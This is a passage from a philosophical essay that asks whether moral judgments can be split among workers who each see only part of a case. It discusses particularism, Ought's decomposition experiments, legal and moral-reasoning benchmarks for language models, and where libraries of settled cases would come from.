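Dancy had also suggested that neural networks could show how a person might classify situations without principles. A network learns from examples, and nobody writes rules into it. Guarini built simple recurrent networks that classified moral cases, and used them to question this suggestion. Even if nobody gave a network a rule, a short standard might describe much of what it does, just as a grammarian can describe the speech of someone who never studied grammar.

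These networks are also relevant to amplification because they seem to divide the work successfully. A simple recurrent network takes in its input one item at a time and combines each new item with an internal record of the earlier ones. An early item can therefore change the effect of a later one, even though the network never receives the whole case at once. The record consists of numbers that training has adjusted to preserve whatever helps with classification, and people can't easily read it. Workers in Ought's tree, by contrast, have to pass on their understanding in words that an outsider can inspect.

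That restriction may bring rules back. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, reports the philosopher Andy Clark's argument that people could not solve moral problems together without rules. Tsu accepts that neural networks do not make rules unimportant, but thinks the rules Clark has in mind, which summarise earlier judgments, are too weak to threaten particularism. A worker could pass on a summary such as "family consent has usually been enough", which would be a good guide until the manager's letter arrived.

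### Asking what might cancel a reason

An obvious repair is to add subquestions about disablers. After one worker reports that the families agreed, other workers ask whether the families understood the study, whether anyone pressured them, and whether they stood to gain from it.

Disablers can have disablers of their own. The manager's letter doesn't spoil the families' consent if he withdrew the threat before they signed, but the withdrawal doesn't help if they never heard about it. The chain might never end, though in practice it usually seems to stop quite soon. If every reason has five possible disablers, each of those has five, and each of those has five, a complete check takes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 questions. Ten features would need 1,550, which is tedious for people but feasible for language models.

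The greater difficulty is that a list of disablers may be incomplete. The philosopher Richard Holton proposes that a sound moral principle contains an unspoken "that's it" clause. For example, if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, the act is wrong. The clause means that no other principle overrides this one on the facts. A list of disablers needs the same clause at the end, and confirming it seems to require the whole file.

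Workers can divide this task among themselves. If the research plan has sixty pages, sixty workers could each read one page and answer the question "Does anything here change whether filming the residents is harmless?" The worker with page 31, which contains the rule that staff must not help residents eat, would surely say yes. A page-by-page search would therefore have found the fact missing from the original tree while keeping each worker's brief short.

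It would miss disablers that are spread over two pages. For example, a Mr Hale might be named on page 12 as the person who gives consent for residents without relatives, and listed on page 44 as one of the sponsor's employees. Neither page looks alarming on its own. Checking every pair of pages would take 1,770 workers at 15 minutes each, or about 440 hours, for one question about one feature.

### Defaults with exceptions

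Another repair gives every feature a usual polarity and lets workers rely on it unless they learn of an exception. Dancy himself allows something like this. He accepts that pain may be bad by default, meaning that something must explain why when it isn't bad, but not when it is. Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who are sympathetic to particularism, hold that lying is wrong under privileged conditions, roughly the normal ones. Conditions are not normal when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, or when people are playing a game in which deception is part of the fun.

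John Horty, whose models of precedent give each factor a fixed polarity, has also worked on reasoning with defaults. A default lets someone draw a conclusion from incomplete information and withdraw it if they find an exception. This suits a tree well, because one worker can report that the consent counts in favour of the study, and a later worker can cancel that report after finding the letter.

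Defaults also differ in how much checking they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Ravi Thakral that compares moral principles to generic statements such as "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", which is acceptable even though most mosquitoes don't carry it. On his account, "pleasure is good" might have far fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong", and a principle against torturing babies for fun might have none. A tree could therefore include checks only for the unreliable defaults.

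The regress returns when someone asks whether conditions are normal. Bluffing is fine in poker, but not against a child who doesn't realise that the money is real. Lance and Little leave such exceptions to the skill of the person applying the generalisation, but a worker with a short brief has little information to use that skill on. This matters little in ordinary cases, where the default is correct. But cases reach an ethics committee partly because they are unusual, so the defaults will be least reliable for the cases where people most want help.

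### Showing every worker the whole case

The remaining repair is to give every worker the complete file but ask each a narrow question, such as "Does the families' agreement count in favour of this study, and how strongly?" This avoids the regress because a worker who has read the whole file can take account of any disabler in it. Ten workers reading sixty pages each would read 600 pages, which is easy for current language models but impossible for people with 15 minutes.

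Seeing more of a case also exposes workers to irrelevant influences. Norcross repeated one of Peter Unger's experiments with several of his own classes. A runaway trolley is heading for six people, and a student can stop it by using a remote control to steer a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. Some students were also given the options of diverting the trolley towards three people or stopping it with a second trolley carrying two people. With those extra options, 75 to 85 per cent of a class said that using the large man was permissible. Without them, 65 to 75 per cent usually said it was not, although one class narrowly went the other way. Yet all the students said the extra options made no moral difference. A worker who never saw the extra options would have avoided this inconsistency.

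A tree of this kind is in effect a panel of judges who have each read the case and been asked to concentrate on one aspect. It may well give better answers than a single judge, and a supervisor can inspect each narrow answer. But it fails the brief test by design. The combination test is no easier to pass, because ten correct reports about how strongly each feature counts still have to be combined into one verdict. Dancy's remark about the architects applies to those reports too.

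### How many features interact?

How much work most of these repairs take depends on how many features interact. We can write any scoring of cases with ten yes-or-no features as a sum of 1,024 terms, one for each subset of the features. There is one constant term, ten for single features, 45 for pairs, 120 for triples, and so on up to one for all ten. If only single features and pairs ever matter, 55 short questions are enough. If every subset can matter, the workers have to consider each possible case separately, so dividing the work saves no effort.

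Longer descriptions produce many more combinations. The 134 items that ProEthica extracted from one engineering case would give 8,911 pairs and 392,084 triples. But the length of a worker's brief depends on how many other features each feature interacts with. If no feature interacts with more than two others, a brief of three facts is enough, however long the file, though somebody still has to find out which three. Testing whether two features interact takes four cases: one with both features, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. Kagan's point applies again here, because in a case with ten features the other eight can be set in 256 ways, and the result may hold for only some of them.

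A supporter of amplification can accept holism and still ask how much the features of a case interact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holism is the claim that any feature that is a reason in one case could behave differently in another. This is compatible with some features counting the same way in every case that anyone actually meets.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that practical wisdom is possible only if a finite number of features can be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affect them in regular ways. If these are few and known, decomposition works, because each brief can list a feature with its conditions and the page-by-page search can find out which conditions hold. But the list would amount to a set of principles with their exceptions written in. The supporter of amplification could then answer the particularist without casuistry,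 by saying that particularism is false. Dancy says principles compatible with holism would be "cosmic accidents". An accidental pattern could still guide workers through familiar cases, but they would have less reason to trust it in a new kind of case.

Tsu thinks there could be infinitely many morally relevant features, because any feature can matter in the right setting. The colour of your shoelaces matters if you have promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones on a date, and acting on a Tuesday matters if the funeral of a friend who died saving your life is that day. If nothing limits such interactions, no finite list of subquestions is complete. A tree of subquestions could still gather facts, but someone would have to judge their importance by considering the whole case, and even that person would have only a finite description of it.

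The examples don't support so strong a conclusion. Shoelaces matter here because of a promise, so the single question "Has anyone promised anything about this?" covers shoelaces, neckties and everything else a person could promise to wear. Tsu replies that someone seriously committed to keeping promises might still overlook the shoelaces after a tiring day. That shows that having a rule doesn't guarantee that someone will notice when it applies, but it doesn't settle whether the list of reasons has an end. A tree can do better than a tired person here, because it can give the question about promises to a worker who has nothing else to do.

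Ordinary moral life seems most likely to contain **many unknown interactions**. Kamm keeps finding new ones, though some may be illusions, and research ethics committees learn about others from scandals. A tree can search page by page, use defaults, and add a question whenever something goes wrong. It would catch the rule on page 31 but might miss Mr Hale. The philosopher Uri Leibowitz allows that practical wisdom, though wide-ranging, can fail in completely new circumstances. If human casuists also fail there, occasional failure doesn't disqualify a tree.

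So the argument for escaping the particularist's objection only partly succeeds. The tree doesn't need a complete set of principles, and Dancy could accept its use of paradigms as reminders of what to look for. But premise 3 is true only of the search. Different workers can find the manager's letter and the consent forms on separate pages, but whoever decides that the letter makes the forms worthless has to consider both together and know that no third document changes the answer.

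## How well do people and models do when each sees only a piece?

A worker who has the families' consent forms but not the manager's letter may misjudge the forms, and experiments can show how often people make such mistakes. In the closest test with human judges, in 2020, Ought asked people to evaluate arguments about film reviews without letting them read the reviews.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

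For each argument, an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if they thought it was false, using subclaims to support it and quotations from the review to support the subclaims. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that might undermine each step.

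Each judge saw one step without the others. Some read a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others read the main claim and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 of these trees, including judgments on shallower versions of the same arguments. (The counts for the shallower versions below include two further trees.)

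| Depth | What a judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step of the full tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Quotations clearly helped, but it is hard to tell whether subclaims added anything, since the judges got 33 claims right at depth 1 and 34 at depth 2. Someone who rejected every claim unread would have scored 0.51. With the full trees, the judges beat that score mainly by accepting ten true claims, but they still rejected the other fourteen true claims.

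Even these figures overstate accuracy, because Ought chose its scoring rules after seeing the data. Several people judged each step, so Ought needed a way to pool their estimates and a threshold for calling a step likely, and it picked both separately for each depth. At depth 2, the best rule was to pass a step if nearly all its estimates were above 23 per cent. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy at depth 2 drops to 0.55. The results depend so much on the rule because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. On average, they also thought most steps were more likely true than not, even when the expert knew the claim was false.

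The experiment is better evidence about the brief test than about the combination test. Rejecting an argument for one bad step makes sense if the conclusion depends on every step, but Jonsen and Toulmin compared a casuist's considerations to the strands of a rope, which can hold even if one breaks. The residents' hunger doesn't make the families' consent false, and somebody still has to weigh the two. Also, people who had read the whole review chose what Ought's judges saw, and workers in a moral tree might not have that help.

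### What the rest of the review would have told them

Ought examined the mistakes under a less flattering rule, which accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Some of the false claims rested on a quotation that the rest of the review cancelled. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults, and one of them had graduated from college. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text, Ought describes such cases as

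P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The second expert knew that the quotation was misleading but often couldn't show it. Sometimes quoting 300 characters would have corrected the impression when quoting 200 would not. In other cases the context was spread throughout a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Part of this problem comes from Ought's rules, which let the second expert reply only with quotations. Ought suggested allowing replies in the expert's own words, and "these people are adults" would have been enough here. But that only works if someone has read everything and knows which quotation will mislead, and nobody has in a tree where every worker gets only a short brief.

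Missing evidence was even harder to spot. It played a part in eight of the nine false claims that the judges accepted. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they looked convincing, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no quotation could show that the review lacked a sentence supporting the claim. A research plan that omits who will feed the residents would pose the same difficulty.

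The opposite failure occurred when a passage conveyed something that none of its sentences stated. One review describes a woman called Ruth who puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her novel. A reader can tell that the reviewer likes the film, yet no single sentence says much about its quality. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the twelve rejections of true claims. (The experts' own mistakes in writing the arguments contributed to eight, so division doesn't deserve all the blame.)

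In a moral case, as in Ruth's paragraph, the significance of a detail can depend on the rest of the account. In Arras's case of a tuberculosis patient, a worker who learned only that the hospital never connected the patient's television would report a trivial grievance, while someone who read the whole account would suspect neglect. Ought expected larger trees to handle such passages better, but it only tested trees up to depth 2.

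### Ten minutes a person

An earlier experiment by the same organisation, in autumn 2018, limited people's time instead of what they could see. Programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay, and each had ten minutes with the code and notes so far before handing over to somebody new. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

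The low success rate proves little, because many puzzles attracted only a few people and nobody ran a proper comparison with solo work. In the longest relay, which passed through 41 people, a single wrong line of code survived to the end because nobody could understand the whole program in ten minutes. One participant remembered sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading, and making the most progress when the previous person had left a next step that needed no knowledge of the whole puzzle.

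By 2023 Ought was dividing work among calls to a language model. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, started with a simple program that picked the most relevant paragraph of a medical paper and answered a question from it. They looked for the step that was failing, improved it and repeated the process. On whether a trial had used a placebo, accuracy rose from 71 to 98 per cent, almost entirely because the new program asked the question of every paragraph and pooled the answers. This is the page-by-page search that would have found the rule on page 31. (A crude search for words such as "placebo" scored 94 per cent, so the task was not a demanding one.)

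Describing the placebo was harder, since papers often scatter the details. Accuracy on that task rose from 25 to 65 per cent, on only 20 papers. Accuracy on how many patients had stuck to their treatment rose from 53 to 70 per cent. The original program had missed this information in 51 places where the paper gave it, every time because it had picked the wrong paragraph.

The model, text-davinci-002, is long obsolete, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. The developers also needed the correct answers to find which step to repair. People building a moral tree could do the same with settled cases, but not with the new cases they want answered.

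### The stages of a legal comparison

Researchers have tested newer models on separate parts of the factor-based comparison that HYPO and CATO began. The first part is finding the factors in a story. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested whether the internal activity of three small open models shows which of CATO's 26 factors a passage contains. For every factor, a simple classifier using that activity scored a passage with the factor above one without it at least 99.8 per cent of the time.

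However, a classifier that used only single words and word pairs did nearly as well. The passages were two to four sentences long, and other models had written each one to express a particular factor. So a short brief is enough when a passage plainly states a factor that experts have already defined. The nursing-home case was difficult because nobody had put "will anyone go without care?" on the list.

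*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the comparison itself, with 253 items at each of three stages. The models received two cases, each as a list of four factors. At the second and third stages they also received CATO's hierarchy of factors and broader concerns. The lost child from the earlier promise example can illustrate the stages, with Anna's injured cyclist as the precedent.

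1. The model lists the distinctions, meaning the differences that weaken the precedent. *Injured* is one, because it helped to decide Anna's case and is absent from the new one.
2. The model decides whether each side could make something of a given distinction. Someone defending the precedent can downplay *injured* if the new case has another factor that supports the same concern, as *lost* supports *in danger*. An opponent can emphasise it if the new case has no such factor.
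3. The model lists all the significant distinctions, which are those that an opponent can emphasise and a defender cannot downplay.

Every model scored 100 per cent at the first stage. The reasoning models scored between 65 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92 per cent (GPT-5) at the second stage, and between 11 and 34 per cent at the third. A version of Qwen3 that did not reason before answering scored 30 per cent at the second stage and zero at the third. All these models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

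The drop at the third stage looks like bad news for combining answers, but it may be good news for division. A model passed an item only if its whole list was right, and two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 had judged eight distinctions as accurately as it did at the second stage, with independent errors, it would have produced a perfect list in

0.921⁸ ≈ 0.52

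of the items. It actually managed fewer than 34 per cent. Asking about each distinction separately and applying the definition of significance to the answers might therefore have worked better than asking for everything at once. The estimate is rough, because the distinctions at the third stage may have been harder.

Even a perfect score would not measure the moral part of the comparison, because the rules define what makes a distinction significant and people have already marked each link in the hierarchy as strong or weak. The models also saw both complete lists of factors, so the experiment did not test what happens when a worker sees only one.

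*MASLegalBench* (2025) comes closer to testing how well separate pieces can be combined. It had separate agents handle matters such as legal rules and common sense, and a further model reach the answer from their output. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as that further model and a keyword search supplying the text, accuracy was between 24 and 39 per cent, worse than guessing. The model often declined to answer on the grounds that it had too little context, and richer context generally improved the results. Declining may well have been sensible, just as a person asked to approve the nursing-home study from a few one-line reports should ask for the file.

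Debate between agents is a different arrangement, but it bears on which models could serve as workers. In *L-MAD* (2026), groups of debating agents beat single agents on legal questions when the models were moderately capable. With the strongest models, one agent sampled several times did as well or slightly better. With weak models such as Llama 3.1 8B, debate made the answers worse. This is discouraging for amplification, which starts from weak reasoners, although its workers would answer smaller questions than these agents did.

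### One criterion at a time

There is more evidence about dividing the question while leaving the case whole. Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had models including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the criteria both one at a time and all together. It made separate judgments its main method because of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. This effect closely resembles the coherence shifts in the libel experiment.

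Splitting coarse criteria into yes-or-no ones can also help. *Prosa* (2026) describes earlier work in which this made the markers more accurate. The procedure also removed overlapping criteria, which would stop a combiner from counting the nursing home's review board and its ethics committee twice.

But splitting sometimes reduces accuracy. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which is much more recent than the models in the legal tests. The models decided whether a reference text supported an answer, either by breaking the answer into separate claims or by judging it as a whole, with closely matched instructions. On one set of questions, judging the whole answer was better for all four models, by 7 to 15.5 points. On a second set, where answers could be long lists, it was better by about 2 to 7 points.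 On a third, splitting did at least as well with every model.

Smaller judgments are not always better, even for facts, where each claim is usually true or false regardless of the others. Moral features interact more than factual claims do, so splitting moral judgments would probably reduce their quality more.

### Marks for the steps of moral reasoning

Most tests of moral reasoning in language models mark only the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) marks the reasoning, using 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy. Some criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, and others concern integrating them, which includes making reasonable trade-offs where they conflict. Fourteen models from 2025, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, produced reasoning for half the dilemmas. Every one of them met a smaller share of the criteria for integrating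 than of those for identifying. The averages were 47.9 and 52.7 per cent. (The paper's text gives 41.5 per cent for integrating, which doesn't match its own table.)

The five-point gap is small, and a check on the rubrics is more informative. Experts wrote high-quality reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, and a second group wrote equally careful reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. This was the intended result, because a rubric shouldn't favour one side of a real dilemma. For a tree, though, it means that a combiner could receive a respectable mark on every consideration and still be unable to determine which verdict to give.

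Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the low scores underrate the models. They asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had, and checked how many of the philosophers' considerations the models' rubrics included. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 per cent, GPT-5.4 covered 88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84. The three had scored only about 70 per cent in open-ended answers to the same cases. Zhu and Lazar also had models rewrite the 44 per cent of criteria that seemed too tied to one line of argument. Average scores then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

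This is good evidence that models can list considerations, which looked like the easiest part of casuistry to divide, but it may not be evidence of much more. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 per cent of the considerations, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the measure seems to reward listing many considerations, while a casuist also has to leave some out.

Rewriting the criteria raises a similar doubt. Some of the philosophers' criteria required an answer both to mention a consideration and to explain how it affects the overall reasoning. Zhu and Lazar treat such double requirements as a flaw, which is fair if a criterion is supposed to test one thing. But particularists say the pieces leave out how one consideration affects the rest, and scores would naturally rise if the revised criteria required less explanation of this. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics cannot test whether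 a recommendation coheres with the weighing that came before it.

Compared with the public, models did worse at identifying morally relevant features when a story also contained many irrelevant facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and members of the public to identify the morally relevant features of a story, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of responses. On twelve stories from earlier research, four of the six models beat the public at identifying features. In a second experiment, which used twelve new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, no model beat the public at this task and three did worse. The estimates imply that people would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choice of features to the human one about 41 per cent of the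 time.

None of the six models was reliably better or worse than the public at drawing clear conclusions from the buried stories. Each response built on its own earlier steps, so a model that missed a fact had less to combine, and the result doesn't establish that finding facts is harder than combining them. Kilov and colleagues recommend giving every model the same input at each stage. The human responses were also chosen as the best of several, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are even older than those in *MoReBench*.

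In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models arguments from encyclopedia articles on ethics with either the premises or the conclusion missing. Every model was worse at recovering the conclusion from the premises than the premises from the conclusion. But much of the difficulty with conclusions came from the marking, because models lost points for offering several when the answer key had one.

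In a follow-up, removing the passage that contained the argument barely hurt the models' performance and often improved it, apparently because they had already learned the arguments in training. A tree might likewise reach the right answer about Thomson's violinist because its models were trained on fifty years of commentary.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to have tested a tree of moral analogies. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate moral competence in language models. All but one scored verdicts. Only one required models to pick out what mattered from raw information, and three tested whether models requested more information when they needed it. The later studies described above split up the grading of an answer or the stages of a comparison, but they still give the model the whole case.

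A direct test would need new cases, each with a file of about ten pages and the same small set of paradigm cases. It would compare four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the workers see | What the person or model giving the verdict sees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole case | No separate workers | The file and the paradigms |
| Full briefs | The file and the paradigms, with one narrow question each | Only the workers' answers |
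| Tree | A short brief and one narrow question each | Only the workers' answers |
| Tree plus file | A short brief and one narrow question each | The workers' answers, the file and the paradigms |

The first three separate the brief test from the combination test. If A is the accuracy of an arrangement, the total cost of division is

A(whole) − A(tree) = [A(whole) − A(full briefs)] + [A(full briefs) − A(tree)].

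The first bracket is the loss from combining answers without seeing the case, and the second is the loss from shortening the briefs. The particularist expects the first loss to be large, especially where reasons conflict. The fourth arrangement tests the more modest claim that the workers' reports help someone who will judge the whole case anyway. To keep the comparison fair, judges of the whole case should get as much total time or computation as the tree, perhaps by pooling several independent verdicts.

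The files should come in pairs that differ in one fact. In one version of the nursing-home file, the manager writes to the families that residents will keep their beds whatever they decide. In the other, he writes that residents may lose them. The consent forms, on a different page, are the same in both versions. A panel of ethicists would read both versions in full, and the experiment would keep the pairs whose two versions clearly received opposite verdicts. A tree that never connects the letter with the forms will give both versions the same verdict, so it will be right exactly half the time. Other pairs should differ in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the dining room, to detect a tree that changes its verdict whenever anything changes.

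Ought's experiment was too small to detect moderate differences. Suppose two arrangements differ by ten percentage points in the share of pairs they get entirely right, and one succeeds where the other fails on a fifth of the pairs. An experiment would need about 155 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The researchers should also fix the rules for pooling answers on a separate set of pairs, so that they can't choose whichever rule gives the tree the best score.

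The test should include people as well as models. A model can read ten pages as easily as one, so short briefs save it little, whereas a person with 15 minutes has to choose what to read. It would also help to let the workers open more of the file on request and to count the pages they open. If they do well only after opening nearly all of the file, the test of short briefs has failed, even though the verdicts are right.

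The panel's verdicts would have to serve as the correct answers, and a panel can be wrong. Requiring clear agreement also removes many of the cases that people most need help with. Comparing pairs of cases partly solves this problem, because ethicists who disagree about whether either version of a study is acceptable may still agree that the one with the threat is worse. The tree could then make the same comparison.

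## Where would the settled cases come from, and do they improve AI judgments?

A tree that compares the nursing-home study with settled cases first needs a library of such cases. Jonsen and Toulmin thought ordinary people already reason from cases, which should make the library easy to fill. Their main evidence was the National Commission. Braunack-Mayer (2001), in *Casuistry as bioethical method*, objected that the commissioners were a select group discussing problems most people never face. She looked for casuistry among family doctors instead.

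### Stories from family doctors

In 1993 she asked fifteen general practitioners in South Australia about an ethical problem from their own work, and analysed the thirteen interviews that had recorded clearly. While discussing their problems, the doctors told 84 other stories, all but five set in a clinic or hospital. One doctor told two and another fourteen.

Much of what they said looks like casuistry. A doctor whom she calls Dr Kingsford believed in being honest with patients, but would never tell anyone that they had six months to live. To support the exception, he told the story of a woman with lung cancer whom a hospital had given a few months. Two and a half years later she was still spending most of her time at home, often frightened and wondering why the hospital had not asked her back. He had narrowed the maxim of honesty to fit a case, as Jonsen's casuist would.

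The doctors often lacked clear paradigms. They relied on private memories, whereas Jonsen's examples, such as the Quinlan case, are public, and people argued about them for years before they agreed. Eight of the thirteen doctors sometimes asked colleagues for advice, but two said they regretted never discussing ethics with colleagues.

They also didn't always choose stories with an obvious verdict. Dr Silverman traced his views on confidentiality to a fellow medical student with tuberculosis, whose test result reached the ward staff before anyone told the student. The student lost a year of training, although Dr Silverman thought the student had stopped being infectious as soon as treatment began. Someone responsible for the other patients on that ward might draw a different lesson.

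In 49 of the 84 stories, the doctor stated a rule and used the story to illustrate it. A principlist could say that the rule alone decided the matter. The interviews can't rule this out, because the doctors were explaining their views to a researcher, sometimes long after the events. They had also volunteered for a study of ethics, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. Braunack-Mayer concludes that everyday moral reasoning is partly casuistic, but less so than Jonsen and Toulmin suggest.

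Asking experienced people for their cases would produce many stories but few paradigms. To get paradigms, somebody has to publish the stories, let others argue about them, and keep the ones they end up agreeing on.

### Who chooses the cases?

In 1994 the philosopher Loretta Kopelman argued that bias can enter at every stage of reasoning from cases, including when people describe, frame, select and compare them. By bias she meant an unwarranted inclination or a special perspective that leads to mistaken or one-sided judgments. Selection is especially hard to check because the omitted cases are not there to examine. For example, if a hospital built its library of cases from disputes that reached its ethics committee, the library would contain many quarrels between doctors and families but very few cases about patients with no relatives to complain on their behalf.

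Bias can affect other methods besides casuistry, since someone who applies the four principles also has to decide which facts to mention. Magelssen, Pedersen and Førde, in *Sources of bias in clinical ethics case deliberation*, treat it as a general hazard for ethics committees, which should identify it and reduce it where they can. Strong's method helps a little because it requires the casuist to find a paradigm for each option, so she can't stop at the one that suits her.

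A tree could add another safeguard. If people settle the library before a new case arises, they can't choose paradigms to get the verdict they want in that case. This prevents favouritism, but it doesn't correct blind spots that all the selectors share.

### Whose verdicts count as settled?

The philosopher Kevin Wildes made a more basic objection in 1993. Jonsen and Toulmin had taken their model from the Roman Catholic confessional, where priest and penitent shared a morality and accepted the same authority. Wildes thought one could not simply apply the model to disputes between people who share neither. James Tallmon replied that Jonsen and Toulmin were offering a method of reasoning, not a set of moral beliefs. Wildes answered that the method still needs some moral content, and that Tallmon had supplied it himself by assuming a medical community with a shared moral vision.

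*Bioethics Reconsidered* goes further, arguing that when people really disagree, as they do about abortion and physician-assisted suicide, appealing to casuistry only emphasizes their differences.

Wildes seems right that paradigms need a community, but the community can be small, and its members need not agree about everything. The members of an online forum may agree about which comments are abusive while disagreeing about religion. So one answer to Wildes is to give each community its own library of settled cases, which works as long as a case belongs to one community. In the nursing home, the researchers, the families and the residents might each want a different library, and somebody would have to choose among them.

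Agreement can also go out of date. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, a paper on deciding whether health systems should adopt new treatments, lists among casuistry's shortcomings that values can change between past precedents and present cases. A library of settled cases therefore needs somebody with the authority to overrule its paradigms.

### A library of questions about the law

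*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a four-step process for building a library of cases for AI systems and tries out parts of it on legal advice.

1. Researchers collect "seed" cases, which are questions that someone might ask an AI. They gathered 33 about the law, many of them from a Reddit forum.
2. Experts discuss which kinds of response would be acceptable and name the "key dimensions" that affect their choice. Twenty legal experts did this in six online workshops. The possible responses included refusing, giving general advice, answering with specific facts and asking a follow-up question.
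3. A language model, GPT-4, writes variations on each case by changing it along one dimension.
4. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be. They can also correct the variations.

In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company collects and sells users' data and asks what the company's legal strategy should include. The experts wanted to know where the company operates, what kind of data it collects, whether children play the games, what its advertisers collect, and what the terms of service say. The library would record which kinds of answer people think an AI should give this owner, not whether selling the data is wrong.

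GPT-4's variations show how easily bias enters a description. Three of them were supposed to change only what the advertisers collect, but in all three the owner also asks specifically about privacy law and users' consent, which the original question never mentioned. In the original, the owner had only noted the sale of data in the terms of service, but in one variation the owner calls it "a fact we clearly communicate". These changes direct the reader to the relevant issues and make the company sound more open. People who rate such a case will find it easier than the original, and the library will offer less practice at noticing what matters. The public can correct the variations only if somebody notices the problem.

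The experts' dimensions are looser than the factors in HYPO, which are a ready-made list of relevant features. "Whether children play the games" has no weight and no fixed polarity, and the experts named it for a particular case after reading all of it. The dimensions are more like Jonsen's four topics, which a casuist uses to decide where to look.

They become more like a fixed list at the third step, because the library grows only along the dimensions that the experts named. If the experts forgot one, the variations would cover it only by accident. Changing one dimension at a time also misses interactions between dimensions. With five dimensions and three settings for each, GPT-4 would write 15 variations of a case, but covering every combination would take 3⁵ = 243. Selling data might be tolerable if the players are adults, and advertising to children might be tolerable if nobody keeps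 their data, but a library built one dimension at a time might never include a company that sells children's data to its advertisers.

Feng and colleagues described how to build the library, without testing whether it improves a model's answers.

### Do precedents work better than written rules?

Two members of the same team later tested precedents on other tasks in *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025). In one task, people and a language model decided whether to keep or remove comments on Reddit, and the correct answer was whatever the forum's moderators had done. In the other, the people and the model rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating from a particular group of people.

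For each new item, a program retrieved the fifteen past items that were closest in meaning. It measured closeness with text embeddings, which represent similar texts as similar lists of numbers. A person or the model then decided whether each past item applied as a precedent. The verdict was the most common decision among the chosen precedents, and the closest one broke any tie. For comparison, other people and the model judged the same items using either the forum's published rules or guidelines on toxicity.

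The 95 participants either came from the forums or had experience of online abuse similar to that of the original raters. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old. The table shows the accuracy of the verdicts from precedents minus the accuracy of the verdicts from rules, in percentage points.

| Group | Task | Gain with people | Gain with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Games | Keep or remove | 16.0 | 32.9 |
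| r/Coronavirus | Keep or remove | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | Keep or remove | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Have seen toxic posts, never a target | Rate toxicity | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Have seen toxic posts and been a target | Rate toxicity | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, but the samples are small. The figure for people in r/Coronavirus comes from one batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang aimed for three people per batch under each method, so a gain of 23.3 points is about seven more correct judgments out of thirty. Because there are five groups to test, a strict standard would require a p-value below 0.01 for each result. Three of the model's gains meet that standard, and none of the human gains clearly does.

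Treating the moderators' own decisions as the correct answers also favours precedents. Moderators have habits that their published rules don't mention, and fifteen past decisions show some of them. This helps a forum that wants consistent moderation. In ethics, the equivalent would be predicting a committee's decisions, which could be consistently wrong.

### Should precedents bind?

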